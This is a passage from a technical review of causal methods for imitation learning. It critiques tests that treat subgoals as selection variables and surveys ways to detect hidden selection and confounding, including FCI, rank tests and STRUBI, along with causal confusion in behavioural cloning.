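The Color data are synthetic, with 100 sequences of 300 steps for each version. Color-3 consists of runs of three reds, three yellows or three blues. Color-10 alternates between two longer patterns, one of which is three reds, three yellows and four blues. The state is the current colour's number (1 for red, 2 for yellow, 3 for blue) plus noise, and the subgoal indicates the colour to move to next.

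| p-value for independence | Driving, single-step | Driving, multi-step | Color-3 | Color-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-step | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Carry-over | 0.0000001 | 0.008 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Next-state | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

All of this matches the pattern for a selection variable, and the paper concludes that subgoals are essentially selection variables.

The next-state results are weaker evidence than they look, for reasons the paper does not discuss. If two variables are independent, a well-calibrated test gives p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of about 0.5. An average of 0.99 over 100 sequences is far too high. The likely explanation is that the Color program computes the action from the state and the subgoal in such a way that the state and action together determine the subgoal. The subgoal then could not vary once the state and action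 were fixed, so the test would be unable to detect any dependence.

Something similar may be true of Driving. If the car moves at constant speed, its position, heading and rate of turn determine its next position, so no label could improve the prediction. More generally, in a Markov decision process, which is the paper's setting, any goal fixed beforehand will pass the next-state test, so the test really checks whether the recorded state is complete.

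The Driving p-values also vary oddly little. Their reported variance is below 0.001, whereas p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of about 0.083. The p-values may largely repeat one another, because neighbouring moments of a drive are nearly alike and subsets of the same pool may overlap. If so, the averages of 0.40 and 0.65 each provide little more evidence than a single test.

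### Where the subgoal labels came from

For Color, the program that generated the data supplied the subgoals. For Driving, neither the description of the experiment nor the data appendix explains how each moment was labelled, and the meaning of the results depends on how this was done.

The labels must have changed during the drive or contained noise. If the label had simply been the path, yellow or blue, it would have stayed the same for the whole drive. Holding gₜ₊₁ fixed would then also have fixed gₜ, and the carry-over test could not have detected anything.

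The subgoal labels may have come from the paper's own method for finding subtasks, which searches the recordings for recurring patterns of states and actions. An appendix gives a formula for converting its output into subgoals. Labels made this way are computed from the recorded states and actions, so they are an effect of them, whatever the driver had in mind. Holding the labels fixed can create dependence between state and action, just as conditioning on "at least one head" did for the two coins. We would then learn only about the labelling method from the within-step test, not about the driver.

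Noisy labels cause a different problem by making the within-step test misclassify a confounder as a selection variable. Suppose the car ahead slows in two thirds of the braking clips and the driver brakes exactly when it does. With perfect labels for "slowing", the driver always brakes in the clips labelled "slowing" and never in the others, so braking is unrelated to the gap within each group. Suppose instead that an annotator gets one label in ten wrong. Among the clips labelled "slowing", drivers then brake in every clip with a small gap but in only 90% of those with a large gap, because the mislabelled clips all have a large gap and no braking. With enough clips, the test detects this dependence and classifies the slowing car as a selection variable, although it is a confounder.

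Noise in the labels can also distort the carry-over test. If the confounder lasts for several steps, successive labels are imperfect readings of the same confounder, so the earlier label still helps predict the action even when the later one is known. The Color subgoals also contain added noise, but the program seems to have computed the actions from the noisy values, which would avoid the problem.

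### A goal that causes the action passes all three tests

The paper does not apply its tests to the goal-as-cause structure, gₜ → aₜ ← sₜ, so the following derivation is this report's own. The graph keeps the environment's transition rule and the arrow gₜ → gₜ₊₁, and adds the arrow sₜ → aₜ.

1. Within-step test. The arrow sₜ → aₜ connects state and action directly. Holding the goal fixed cannot close a path with nothing in between, so they are dependent.
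2. Carry-over test. The path gₜ → aₜ → sₜ₊₁ → aₜ₊₁ has no colliders and doesn't pass through gₜ₊₁. Holding gₜ₊₁ fixed leaves it open, so the earlier goal and the later action are dependent.
3. Next-state test. Holding the action fixed closes gₜ → aₜ → sₜ₊₁. It also opens the collider in gₜ → aₜ ← sₜ → sₜ₊₁, but that path then goes through sₜ, which is fixed too and closes it. Routes through earlier steps have to enter sₜ₊₁ by way of sₜ or aₜ, which both block them. A route through later steps, such as gₜ → gₜ₊₁ → aₜ₊₁ ← sₜ₊₁, meets a collider that nobody has held fixed. The goal and the next state are independent.

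The answers are dependent, dependent and independent, the same as for a selection variable. They don't change if the demonstrator picks a goal to suit the situation, which adds an arrow from sₜ to gₜ.

We can follow all of this in the Color data, where the subgoal causes the action. Suppose the current colour is red (1) and the subgoal is blue (3). The action is the difference, +2, and the next state is 3 plus a little noise. (The appendix prints the difference as state minus subgoal, which would move the state away from its target. The tests come out the same either way.)

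- With the subgoal fixed at blue, the action is +2 from red, +1 from yellow and 0 from blue, so it depends on the state.
- With the next subgoal fixed at yellow, the next action is about −1 if the previous subgoal was blue and about +1 if it was red. The previous subgoal still matters because it determined where the state ended up.
- The next state is the current state plus the action plus fresh noise, so the subgoal has nothing to add.

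These are the three results that the paper reports as evidence of selection, and they come from data in which no selection took place.

If the results for Driving are sound and the labels accurate, the tests rule out the subgoal as a confounder or intermediate that accounts for the whole link between position and steering. But a driver following a curved path has to steer according to the car's position whatever the subgoal, and the within-step test would detect that dependence too.

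### Propositions 4 and 5

An appendix to the paper relaxes some of the assumptions. Proposition 4 allows confounders, selection variables and intermediates to operate at the same time, with dₜ denoting the whole set. If state and action are still dependent given dₜ, the set must include a selection variable. The motivating example is a person on the way to school, who may have a subgoal and also be influenced by the weather.

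The condition is hard to meet in practice because the analyst has to record every confounder and intermediate variable. An unrecorded confounder keeps state and action dependent, so the test indicates a selection variable that may not exist.

Proposition 5 shows that the conclusion of Proposition 1 still holds when a shared higher goal replaces the direct arrows between subgoals. Both propositions assume there is no direct arrow from state to action, so neither helps distinguish a selection variable from a goal that causes the action.

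The main limitation Qiu and colleagues acknowledge is that they can't yet handle data in which several factors are at work, such as confounders together with selection. Proposition 4 can detect selection in such a mixture, but it doesn't recover the rest of the structure. They suggest that confounders may correspond to other changes between datasets, such as different physics or a different robot body, and leave these to future work.

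### Holding later subgoals fixed

The subgoals in the tests also don't fit the strict definition of a selection variable in *When Selection Meets Intervention* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2025). Under that definition, a selection variable is binary and has no effects of its own, and a case enters the data only if every selection variable equals 1. The subgoals take several values within one dataset, and each influences the next. A strict selection variable could not be tested in this way, since it has the same value in every recording.

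Suppose we relax the definition to require only that the recordings were selected according to their subgoals. Selection then applies at every step, including the next one. But the proof of Proposition 3 requires that gₜ₊₁ not be conditioned on, so that the path gₜ → gₜ₊₁ ← sₜ₊₁ stays closed. Selecting on gₜ₊₁ opens this path, and under faithfulness the next-state test should then find dependence.

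Suppose an editor marks each moment in a driving clip as a pass if the gap is large or the previous moment passed, and as a fail otherwise. The editor keeps only clips whose latest moment passes. In every kept clip where the previous moment failed, the current gap must be large. Among kept clips, the previous mark therefore predicts the current gap, even when the previous gap and whether the driver braked are already known.

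If instead the recordings were not selected by subgoal and the tests condition only on the variables they list, Proposition 3 is correct. But in unselected data, the selection graph makes state and action independent unless we condition on the subgoal, because nothing causes the action and every path between the two contains a collider that is not conditioned on. A clone that sees only the state could then learn nothing from it about which action to take. This contradicts the paper's account, in which the subgoal is the source of the dependence between state and action.

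The paper uses both versions. The proof of Proposition 3 leaves the next subgoal free, while the comparison with Levine's planning as inference fixes the success variable at every step. Levine's graph avoids the difficulty because it has no arrows between success variables, so fixing one doesn't connect its neighbours. Proposition 5 allows Qiu and colleagues to drop the corresponding arrows from their graph, but a higher goal then links the subgoals, and fixing it opens the path from gₜ through the higher goal to gₜ₊₁ and on to sₜ₊₁. Proposition 5 extends only Proposition 1, and the next-state result no longer holds after this change.

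Open paths may not produce noticeable dependence. The effect may be too weak to detect in 100 trajectories. Alternatively, the chance of meeting the next subgoal may be the product of one factor that depends only on the previous subgoal and another that depends only on the state and action. Selection would then create no dependence between the previous subgoal and the state and action, but the propositions assume faithfulness, which rules out this kind of exact coincidence.

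### Comparing distant steps

*From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which shares two of the earlier paper's three authors, still defines tasks as colliders but changes the graph to sₜ → aₜ → g. The state now causes the action directly, and a task g is a common effect of actions at different times. The within-step test is therefore no longer informative, because state and action are dependent whatever the task is.

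They argue that the task is a collider because a common cause would make the steps of a plan independent once the task is known, as if the steps were isolated events.

But something else usually connects the steps, as with the traveller who took the toll road after a late start. For example, someone driving to the airport makes each turn from wherever the previous turn left the car.

Their main theorem, however, includes a test that removes these links. To test whether moments 4 and 8 belong to the same task, the analyst holds fixed the task and the states on either side of both moments (s₃, s₅, s₇ and s₉), then checks whether s₄ and s₈ are still dependent. Fixing the neighbouring states blocks every path that runs only through time. If the task is a collider, the path s₄ → a₄ → g ← a₈ ← s₈ stays open, so the two states are dependent.

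Zheng and colleagues use the test to discover which moments share a task, but it can also distinguish a goal that causes the actions from one that is their common effect. Suppose that one lasting goal causes the actions at both moments, with a₄ ← g → a₈. Every path between s₄ and s₈ then passes through the goal or a neighbouring state, and conditioning on these blocks it. The two states are therefore conditionally independent, whereas they would be dependent if the goal were a common effect of the actions.

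Independence would count against the collider reading, at least if the data are plentiful. Dependence is weaker evidence for it, because it could have another source, such as an unrecorded trait that lasts through the drive. If some drivers are in a hurry, the hurry affects their actions at both moments, and s₄ and s₈ remain dependent even though the destination causes the turns. A label vaguer than the driver's actual intention would have the same effect.

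Their experiments were not designed to settle which reading is right. In simulations with 10,000 samples, sequences of 8 to 20 steps and 2 to 10 tasks, their procedure recovers the links between tasks and moments more accurately than the 2024 method. But the simulations assume that tasks are colliders. The experiments also use sports videos, where the task labels name the behaviour visible in each frame. These labels describe what the players did, so the actions are a cause of the label even if the players' intentions caused the actions.

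### The first step, and assigning goals at random

The start of a recording is simpler to compare, because no earlier behaviour has linked the goal to the situation. In the goal-as-cause structure, the first state and the first goal are independent, and the first action depends on both. In the selection graph, if nobody has filtered the data, the first state and the first action are independent, and the goal depends on both. An analyst with recorded goals could check which pair is independent. But people often choose goals to suit their circumstances. If the picnickers check the weather before making plans, the first state and the first goal will be dependent in either structure.

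Random assignment removes this complication. According to Luo and colleagues, intervening on a cause changes how often the effect occurs, but not the probability of the effect given the cause. They add that intervening on an effect changes the probability of the cause given the effect, while the cause itself is unaffected.

Suppose an experimenter sets each label at the two taxi firms with identical archives by tossing a coin before the trip. If the label is the dispatcher's slip, a driver given a "left" slip turns left with the same probability as in the archive. If the label is the clerk's note, it no longer predicts the turn.

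Hardly anyone would doubt the result of the experiment if it used human demonstrators and ordinary instructions. It would be more informative for subgoals that an algorithm has extracted from recordings, since nobody knows in advance whether these correspond to anything a demonstrator could be asked to do.

The experimenter also has to keep track of when selection happens. Luo and colleagues imagine a clinic that studies blood glucose and hearing, which are unrelated in the general population but, in the example, both contribute to Alzheimer's disease. The clinic enrols only Alzheimer's patients, which links the two variables. When the clinic then lowers some patients' glucose, their hearing stays the same, but the relation between the two changes. A standard algorithm wrongly infers that hearing affects glucose because it treats the patients as if they were selected after the treatment rather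 than before it.

Selection in a study of demonstrations can happen both before and after the coin toss. If only confident drivers volunteer, the selection comes before the toss, and the experiment still correctly measures how the slip affects those drivers. If the experimenter discards trips that fail to reach the assigned destination, the selection comes after the toss and is a more serious problem. For example, if the road north often floods, "north" slips will be associated with dry weather among the trips that arrive, even though the toss did not depend on the weather. The experimenter should therefore keep every trip, including the failures, and group them by the goal assigned rather than the place reached.

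## Testing for selection when the selecting variable is hidden

Most demonstrations come without recorded goals, so an analyst cannot hold the goal fixed and test what dependence remains. The states and actions can still contain evidence of selection, because with enough variables, selection leaves patterns of dependence and independence that no hidden common cause could produce. A single state and a single action are not enough, and most of the methods below go beyond that case.

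### What independence tests can settle

The standard method is Fast Causal Inference (FCI), an algorithm that runs many conditional independence tests on the recorded variables and outputs a graph of the features shared by all causal structures compatible with the results. *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (Spirtes, Meek and Richardson, 2013; first presented in 1995) shows that the output stays correct when hidden common causes and selection may both be present. The graph is less informative than it would be if selection were known to be absent.

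Each end of a link in the graph has a mark. In *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables*, Colombo, Maathuis and colleagues (2012) explain that an arrowhead at a variable means it causes neither the variable at the other end nor any selection variable. A tail means that it causes at least one of these, but doesn't show which. A circle means that the data don't determine whether the mark should be an arrowhead or a tail.

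If the recordings contain only a state and an action, and the two are dependent, FCI draws a link with a circle at each end. A direct effect, a hidden common cause and selection would all give this result. More data of the same kind would not distinguish them, because the ambiguity remains even with the unlimited sample that Spirtes and colleagues assume.

With four variables, FCI can sometimes establish a cause even though the data may have been selected. Suppose rain and roadworks are unrelated in a set of recordings, both are associated with heavy traffic, and neither helps predict a late arrival once the traffic is known. Traffic must then be a cause of lateness, whatever the hidden variables and filters. If traffic had influenced which trips entered the data, the filter would have linked rain to roadworks, just as "at least one head" linked the two coins.

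An analyst could use the same pattern to detect a direct effect of state on action, which the selection graph of Qiu and colleagues leaves out. The test would need two unrelated influences on the gap to the car ahead, such as the gradient of the road and a randomly chosen starting distance. If neither helps predict braking once the gap is known, the gap affects braking.

Other patterns establish selection. *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (Dai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four variables in a ring. To make this concrete, suppose cars approach a crossroads from the north, east, south and west, and each is fast or slow with equal probability, regardless of the others. Whenever two cars from neighbouring roads are both fast, they crash and destroy the camera, so recordings survive for only seven of the sixteen combinations of speeds. In these recordings,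 the southern car is fast half of the time if the northern car is fast, but only a fifth of the time if the northern car is slow. Once the speeds of the eastern and western cars are known, the northern car's speed gives no further information about the southern car's. The same holds for the eastern and western cars once the speeds of the northern and southern cars are known.

Hidden common causes cannot produce this pair of independences. If a separate rain shower slowed each pair of neighbouring cars, every car would be a collider between two showers, and holding east and west fixed would make north and south dependent. Direct effects between the cars cannot produce the pair either. Causal arrows cannot run in a loop, so at least one car in the ring would have arrows coming in from both sides, making it a collider too. FCI therefore marks all four links with tails at both ends, meaning that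 all four speeds affected which recordings survived.

Zhang (2008), in *On the completeness of orientation rules for causal discovery*, added rules that let FCI recover everything that dependence and independence uniquely determine. Later algorithms of this kind mainly reduce the computation. Colombo and colleagues developed a faster version for large graphs, and *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables* (2026) limits the search to the direct causes and effects of one chosen variable, such as an action in a demonstration. To learn more than FCI can, an analyst needs information beyond independence tests, such as the order of events.

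### Using the order of events

Later events cannot cause earlier ones. Zheng and colleagues (2024) use this fact to sort the links between variables in a sequence X₁, X₂, X₃, … into direct effects, selection and hidden common causes. Their method doesn't need the selection variable to be recorded, because its value is the same for every case in the dataset.

Suppose a dataset gives a car's speed, fast or slow, at four checkpoints on each drive, and each speed influences the next. The first and last speeds are also linked in some other way, perhaps because an editor kept only the drives that were fast at the first or last checkpoint, or because a slow start makes drivers hurry at the end. To tell which, the analyst holds the second speed fixed and checks whether the first and third are related, once without holding the last speed fixed and once with it fixed too.

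If an editor filtered the drives, a drive that started slowly must have finished fast, so it was probably fast at the third checkpoint too. The first and third speeds are therefore dependent, but become independent once the last speed is known. The path between them is X₁ → S ← X₄ ← X₃, where S is the editor's criterion, and holding X₄ fixed closes it.

If slow starters hurry, the results are reversed. With the second speed held fixed, the first and third are independent, because the first affects the third only through the second. Holding the last speed fixed as well makes them dependent, because the last speed is a collider on the path X₁ → X₄ ← X₃. Among drives that finished fast, a slow start already explains the fast finish, so a fast third checkpoint is less likely.

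| Extra link between X₁ and X₄ | X₁ and X₃, holding X₂ fixed | X₁ and X₃, holding X₂ and X₄ fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | dependent | independent |
| Direct effect | independent | dependent |
| Both | dependent | dependent |

The analyst first has to find which pairs of variables are linked. Zheng and colleagues begin by testing each pair while holding fixed the other variables that precede the later of the two. They repeat some of these tests with later variables also held fixed, because selection can make unlinked pairs look linked.

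A hidden common cause of X₁ and X₄ gives the same results as a direct effect of X₁ on X₄, because X₄ is a collider in both cases. A further stage is meant to distinguish them using X₀, the variable before X₁, without conditioning on X₁. If X₁ affects X₄ directly, X₀ and X₄ are dependent. If a hidden variable C causes both X₁ and X₄, the path is X₀ → X₁ ← C → X₄, which is closed.

In this extra stage, the procedure will mistake the hidden common cause for a direct effect if X₁ influences X₂. In that case, X₂ is an effect of the collider X₁. The test leaves X₁ free but holds the variables between X₁ and X₄ fixed, including X₂, which reopens the path. The paper's own eight-variable illustration has this problem. A hidden variable causes X₃ and X₆, and X₃ also influences X₄, which the test holds fixed. By d-separation, X₂ and X₆ are therefore dependent in the test, but the paper reports that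 they are independent. If there are no hidden common causes, the tests that separate selection from direct effects don't rely on this stage.

### What the structural conditions exclude

The filtered drives contain the same two independences as the crossroads recordings. The first and third speeds are independent given the second and fourth, and the second and fourth are independent given the first and third. FCI would therefore detect selection here too, even without being given the order of the checkpoints, but it could not identify which of the four links in the ring come from selection.

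Zheng and colleagues can place the selection between the first and last checkpoints because they assume selection never links neighbours in the sequence. Their procedure labels every link between neighbours as a direct effect. If an editor had linked all four pairs by selection, as the crashes did at the crossroads, the procedure would still output three direct effects and one selection link.

In a demonstration recorded as s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, each state is next to the action taken in it. The structure that Qiu and colleagues propose, sₜ → gₜ ← aₜ, is therefore selection between neighbours, which this procedure would label as a direct effect of state on action.

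An analyst could treat each step as a single variable and look for selection between distant steps. Several other conditions then apply:

- If selection links Xᵢ and Xⱼ, then Xⱼ must also have a link to the variable just before it, and Xᵢ must have no link to the variable just after Xⱼ.
- No more than one earlier variable may affect Xⱼ directly from further back than the previous step.
- If only one variable lies between Xᵢ and Xⱼ, then Xᵢ must not affect it directly.
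- A variable that shares a hidden cause with one variable may not share a hidden cause with any other.

A subgoal that lasts for several steps violates the condition on Xᵢ. If reaching the motorway is a common effect of ten consecutive steps, selection links the first step to the other nine. An intended destination that causes all ten steps violates the condition on hidden causes. The theorems do cover isolated links between distant steps, such as a filter that connects a late departure with a toll road taken an hour later, but most subtasks don't produce isolated links.

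### Simulations and two pieces of music

Zheng and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated sequences of 8 to 20 variables, with linear effects, Gaussian noise and ten repeats of each experiment. They drew 10,000 cases from those in which the selection variables exceeded their average. When the data met the structural conditions, the procedure could identify selection, direct effects and hidden common causes. In a comparison where the data broke the conditions, it still found almost all direct effects between neighbours but also reported some that did not exist. The simulations left out a random half of the links between neighbours, which may have kept the flaw in the extra stage for hidden causes from affecting the results.

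In a speed test with up to ten selection links, the procedure handled about 600 variables in an hour. The number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of variables, whereas the computation FCI needs can grow exponentially. Six hundred variables would cover one of the 300-step Color sequences, with one variable for each state and each action. But there are only 100 of those sequences, and the statistical test used in the simulations cannot hold more variables fixed than there are sequences. Even when they are possible, tests that hold many variables fixed often miss real links, as Colombo and colleagues point out.

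The only application to real data is to music. Zheng and colleagues analysed two guitar parts from the Eagles' "Hotel California" and the strings in César Franck's "Panis Angelicus". Each variable was a segment of one or two bars. In both guitar parts the procedure found selection between the first and fifth bars, which they connect with a chord progression called the Andalusian cadence. In the hymn, it linked two segments whose words both have religious significance.

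This is weak evidence that the procedure finds real selection. Nobody knows the true causal graph of either piece, and the interpretations came after the results. The samples were also values at different frequencies within one recording, rather than separate compositions or performances. Two bars with similar harmony will tend to be strong at the same frequencies, whether or not the composer chose them together.

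### One hidden cause or one filter

Another way to go beyond independence tests is to assume that effects are linear and the noise is Gaussian. Covariances, which measure how far two quantities rise and fall together, then contain additional information. Suppose one hidden variable L causes X₁ to X₄ with strengths λ₁ to λ₄. The covariance of any two is

cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = λᵢ λⱼ var(L),

and it follows that

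cov(X₁, X₃) · cov(X₂, X₄) = cov(X₁, X₄) · cov(X₂, X₃).

The covariances then form a two-by-two table, with X₁ and X₂ as rows and X₃ and X₄ as columns, in which one row is a multiple of the other. The table has rank one, meaning that a single quantity accounts for all the dependence between the two pairs. Independence tests would not detect this, because any two of the four variables are dependent whichever of the others are held fixed.

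Dai and colleagues show that selection can leave the same ranks. In their example, X₁ to X₄ are independent with variance 1, and a filter keeps only cases in which the total Y = X₁ − 2X₂ + 3X₃ − 4X₄ lies between 3 and 10. After the filter, the covariances are

cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = bᵢ bⱼ · (variance of Y after the filter − variance of Y before),

where bᵢ is the slope in a regression of Xᵢ on Y. Again there is one number for each variable and one common factor, so the equality above still holds. Ranks alone cannot distinguish this filter from a hidden common cause.

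Rank tests ignore the signs of the covariances, which can sometimes distinguish selection from a single hidden cause. With one hidden cause, the product of the three covariances among any three variables cannot be negative, because each strength λ appears in it twice. The filter in the example narrows the spread of Y, which makes the factor shared by the covariances negative, and therefore the product too. A negative product thus rules out a single hidden cause, but a positive product is inconclusive, because a filter that keeps only extreme totals would widen the spread and also give a positive product.

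With more measurements, ranks can sometimes distinguish selection from confounding without using signs. Dai and colleagues describe two large groups of measurements that depend on several hidden causes, some of them shared. Adding certain kinds of selection raises the rank of the covariance matrix between the groups, or lowers it when the groups are mixed, in ways that no graph without selection can reproduce. Nobody has worked out in general which structures share the same ranks.

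The method also applies when selection acts on the hidden variables and each of them has at least two measurements of its own. Ranks then show which hidden variables are independent of which, so FCI can treat the hidden variables as if they had been recorded. In simulations with 5 to 20 hidden variables, the method recovered the graph more accurately than three other methods, though it was given the list of which measurements belonged to which hidden variable. Its results on World Values Survey data from Canada, China and Germany suggested that people's trust in others may affect whether they complete the questionnaire. This is plausible, but no independent record of who declined was available to check it.

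A driver's hidden intention might similarly show up in gaze, speed and lane position. The linear assumption is harder to defend for driving, because a slightly smaller gap to the car ahead can require an emergency stop instead of light braking.

### Comparing recordings from different settings

The methods so far treat all recordings as coming from the same conditions. Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2026), in *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts*, use differences between several sets of recordings, which they call contexts. They estimate how every variable depends on its direct causes in each context, then look for changes between contexts.

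Suppose heavy traffic and rain both make drivers slow down, but nobody records the rain. If one set of recordings comes from a wetter month, drivers in that set go slower at a given level of traffic, but the amount of traffic stays the same. Now suppose there is no rain, but an editor keeps only clips above a minimum speed. If the editor raises that minimum for one set, the remaining clips show higher speeds at a given level of traffic. They also contain less traffic, because heavy traffic seldom allows such speeds.

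In general, a change in a hidden common cause alters only the variables it affects directly, whereas a change in selection alters every variable that influences the selection, even indirectly. Nanavati and colleagues prove this for cases with one hidden variable, when nothing else changes between the two contexts. The proof assumes that no numerical coincidence hides the effect of a change.

Ancestral coverage is the number of variables that change together, divided by the size of the same set with all its recorded causes added, direct and indirect. Selection gives a coverage of 1. If a hidden cause affects three variables that have two other recorded causes in total, the coverage is 3/5.

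A hidden cause can also produce a coverage of 1 if it affects a variable and all of that variable's causes. In such cases, Nanavati and colleagues prefer selection as the explanation because it usually needs fewer arrows, but the simpler graph could be wrong.

Their algorithm, STRUBI (for "structural bias identification"), needs a causal graph of the recorded variables, which may itself be an estimate from the data. It has four steps:

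1. For each variable and each pair of contexts, test whether the variable's dependence on its direct causes has changed. Group together the contexts in which it has not.
2. Compare the groupings of different variables. The score is 1 if two variables have identical groupings and about 0 if their groupings are unrelated.
3. Collect variables with related groupings into sets. If a set's average score is below 0.1, label it unbiased.
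4. Label each remaining set as selection if its coverage is at least 0.6, and as confounding otherwise.

The 0.6 threshold is a compromise for limited data. A hidden cause that affects two variables with one other cause between them has a coverage of 2/3, so STRUBI would label it as selection even if every test result were correct. In the paper's simulations, the best threshold rose from 0.46 with 100 samples per context to 0.71 with 1,000.

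### How well STRUBI works

Nanavati and colleagues simulated graphs of 3 to 13 recorded variables with linear and non-linear effects, using 500 samples in each context and twice as many contexts as variables. They kept only samples in the top 15% of the selection variable. Given the true groupings of contexts, STRUBI classified every case correctly. When it estimated the groupings, it made some errors, but it did almost as well with an estimated causal graph as with the true one. It outperformed five alternatives, including two versions of FCI and two of the rank method, whose linear assumptions these data violated.

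The simulations avoided the hardest case, though, in which a hidden cause affects a set of variables that already contains all its members' own causes. Performance also declined when the recorded variables had more changes of their own, which is a concern for demonstrations collected in different places by different people.

The researchers tested STRUBI on real measurements of eleven proteins and other molecules in human immune cells under various chemical treatments. To imitate confounding, they deleted the measurements of a protein called PKC. To imitate selection, they kept only the cells in the top fifth for PKC before deleting its measurements. STRUBI gave the right label each time. In the selection test, it found six of PKC's eight causes, along with some molecules that are not causes in the reference graph. This is better evidence than the music study because the researchers knew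 what they had hidden. But STRUBI also found three pairs of molecules that changed together in the original data, before any deletion or filtering, and the paper suggests that they share biological pathways.

### Could tasks serve as contexts?

Demonstrations of different tasks might provide the contexts that STRUBI needs, but Nanavati and colleagues did not try their method on demonstrations and left data that unfold over time to future work. Using the method this way would address whether a goal is a cause or an effect of behaviour, without requiring the goal to be recorded.

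If a hidden goal causes the actions directly, a new task changes which action the demonstrator takes in each state, but not where the recordings start or how the environment responds to an action. If the recordings were instead selected because they reached a goal, a new task should change all three. For example, among drives that reached a town across a river, the ferry will have run more reliably than usual, because drives that failed to get across are not in the data.

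A five-step task has five states and five actions. If the goal is a cause, only the five actions change, so coverage is 5/10. If the goal is a selection variable that depends on the whole drive, all ten change, so coverage is 1.

The comparison could fail if every action's outcome is certain, because there would be no luck to select for and the environment's responses would look the same under either structure. It could also fail because different tasks often start in different places by design. In the five-step example, a change in the starting state would raise the coverage from 0.5 to 0.6, which is enough for STRUBI to report selection. The method also assumes that each mechanism is the same in most pairs of contexts, so most batches would have to show the same task.

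### What experiments would add

Dai, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *When Selection Meets Intervention*, find that when cases were selected before an experiment, changing only one of two variables may not be enough to show how they are related. In their Alzheimer's clinic example, lowering the patients' glucose leaves their hearing unchanged, but the same would happen if there were no selection and hearing affected glucose. To tell the two explanations apart, the experimenter also has to change the patients' hearing and see whether their glucose changes.

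An action cannot affect the state that came before it, so an experimenter can test for a causal link by changing only the state. For example, if narrowing the gap to the car ahead does not make drivers brake more often, the original link between the gap and braking came from selection or a hidden common cause.

Experiments on selected cases can also create new statistical dependences. Dai, Ng and colleagues imagine an ecologist who studies only fields with many pests. Shrubs attract birds, and birds eat the pests. Before the ecologist plants more shrubs, the number of shrubs doesn't help predict the number of pests once the number of birds is known. After the planting it does, although shrubs still have no direct effect on pests. The ecologist chose the fields based on their pests before the planting, and this selection made the original number of shrubs correlate with other, unmeasured causes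 of pests. The number of birds after the planting no longer accounts for that correlation.

The algorithm that Dai, Ng and colleagues propose combines FCI with experimental data to allow for this, and it does not require knowing which variables the experimenter changed. It assumes no hidden common causes, so it cannot distinguish a hidden common cause from selection. In the driving example, changing the gap and the braking separately would not distinguish them either, because under both explanations changing one would not affect the other. If the suspected selection is an editor's filter, a simpler experiment is to record new drives and keep all of them. The link between gap and braking will disappear if the filter created it and remain if a common cause did.

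## What confounded demonstrations teach a policy, and how to correct it

Suppose a signal is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An expert sees the signal, presses the button with the same number, and always succeeds. A clone that can't see the signal learns only that the expert presses each button half of the time, so it picks a button at random with equal probability. It matches the expert's frequencies exactly but succeeds only half of the time. This is the simplest form of the tail-light problem, and every policy that can't see the signal has the same success rate.

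A partial view of the signal helps a clone less than it could. Suppose the clone has a sensor that agrees with the signal 80% of the time. When the sensor reads 1, the expert presses button 1 in 80% of cases, so the clone does too, but it chooses at random where the expert followed the signal. Its success rate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it always pressed the button the sensor indicated, it would succeed 80% of the time.

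The confounder here is the signal, which causes both the expert's action and the right answer. Researchers also use "confounded" for a different failure, in which the clone's inputs contain everything it needs but it relies on the wrong part of them. The two failures need different corrections.

### When the expert knows more than the clone

A clone can sometimes do without an input that the expert used. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a driver who reacts to car horns and a clone that has cameras but no microphone. A horn sounds when exactly one or all three of the spaces in front of, behind and beside the car are occupied. With cameras covering all three spaces, the clone can work out when a horn would sound, and it matches the driver perfectly. Without the side camera, every policy succeeds half the time.

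Whether hidden context matters therefore depends on the clone's other inputs. Hidden context is also harmless if it affects the outcome only through the action, as the private reasons for accelerating did in the earlier highway example.

An engineer can't score the clone on the recordings, because ordinary demonstrations don't include rewards. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that a policy's expected reward can't be computed from recordings and a causal graph if the reward function is unknown. The engineer can still aim to match the expert's performance without knowing how good it was.

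### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) named the other failure "causal confusion". It gives the example of a car with a dashboard lamp that lights up when the driver brakes. A clone that sees both the road and the dashboard learns to brake when the lamp is on, while a clone with the dashboard masked out learns to brake for pedestrians. Both predict the driver's recorded actions well, but only the clone with the dashboard masked out can drive the car.

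Suppose the driver alternates between 20 video frames of braking and 20 frames of not braking, and the lamp shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame. A clone that learns the rule "brake if the lamp is on" matches the driver in 19 frames out of 20. On the road, the same clone never brakes, because the lamp comes on only after the car has braked.

The lamp and the current braking are correlated because both depend on what happened a moment earlier. The driver was already braking, which lit the lamp, and the pedestrian who caused the braking is still in the road. When the clone takes over, its own actions control the lamp, and the correlation disappears. This clone does worse because it has an extra input, whereas the clone in the button example failed because it lacked one.

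De Haan and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained pairs of networks with the same architecture on the same demonstrations. One network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but the networks with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform the tasks as well as their counterparts, or never did. In Pong, the network with the extra input played worse even though it predicted the expert's actions better.

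De Haan and colleagues also point to an earlier driving study by Wang and colleagues, set in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy given the car's recent path predicted held-out actions better than one without it, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4 on average). This setup is more natural than the number in the corner of the screen, since engineers have good reasons to give a driving policy some memory.

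### Finding the real causes by experiment

To correct the problem, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs. During training, a random mask switches some inputs off, and the network is told which ones. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ masks, each standing for a hypothesis about what the expert was reacting to. The learner then looks for the right mask in one of two ways:

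- It can run the policy with different masks and record the total reward of each run. A linear regression then estimates how much each input contributes to the reward.
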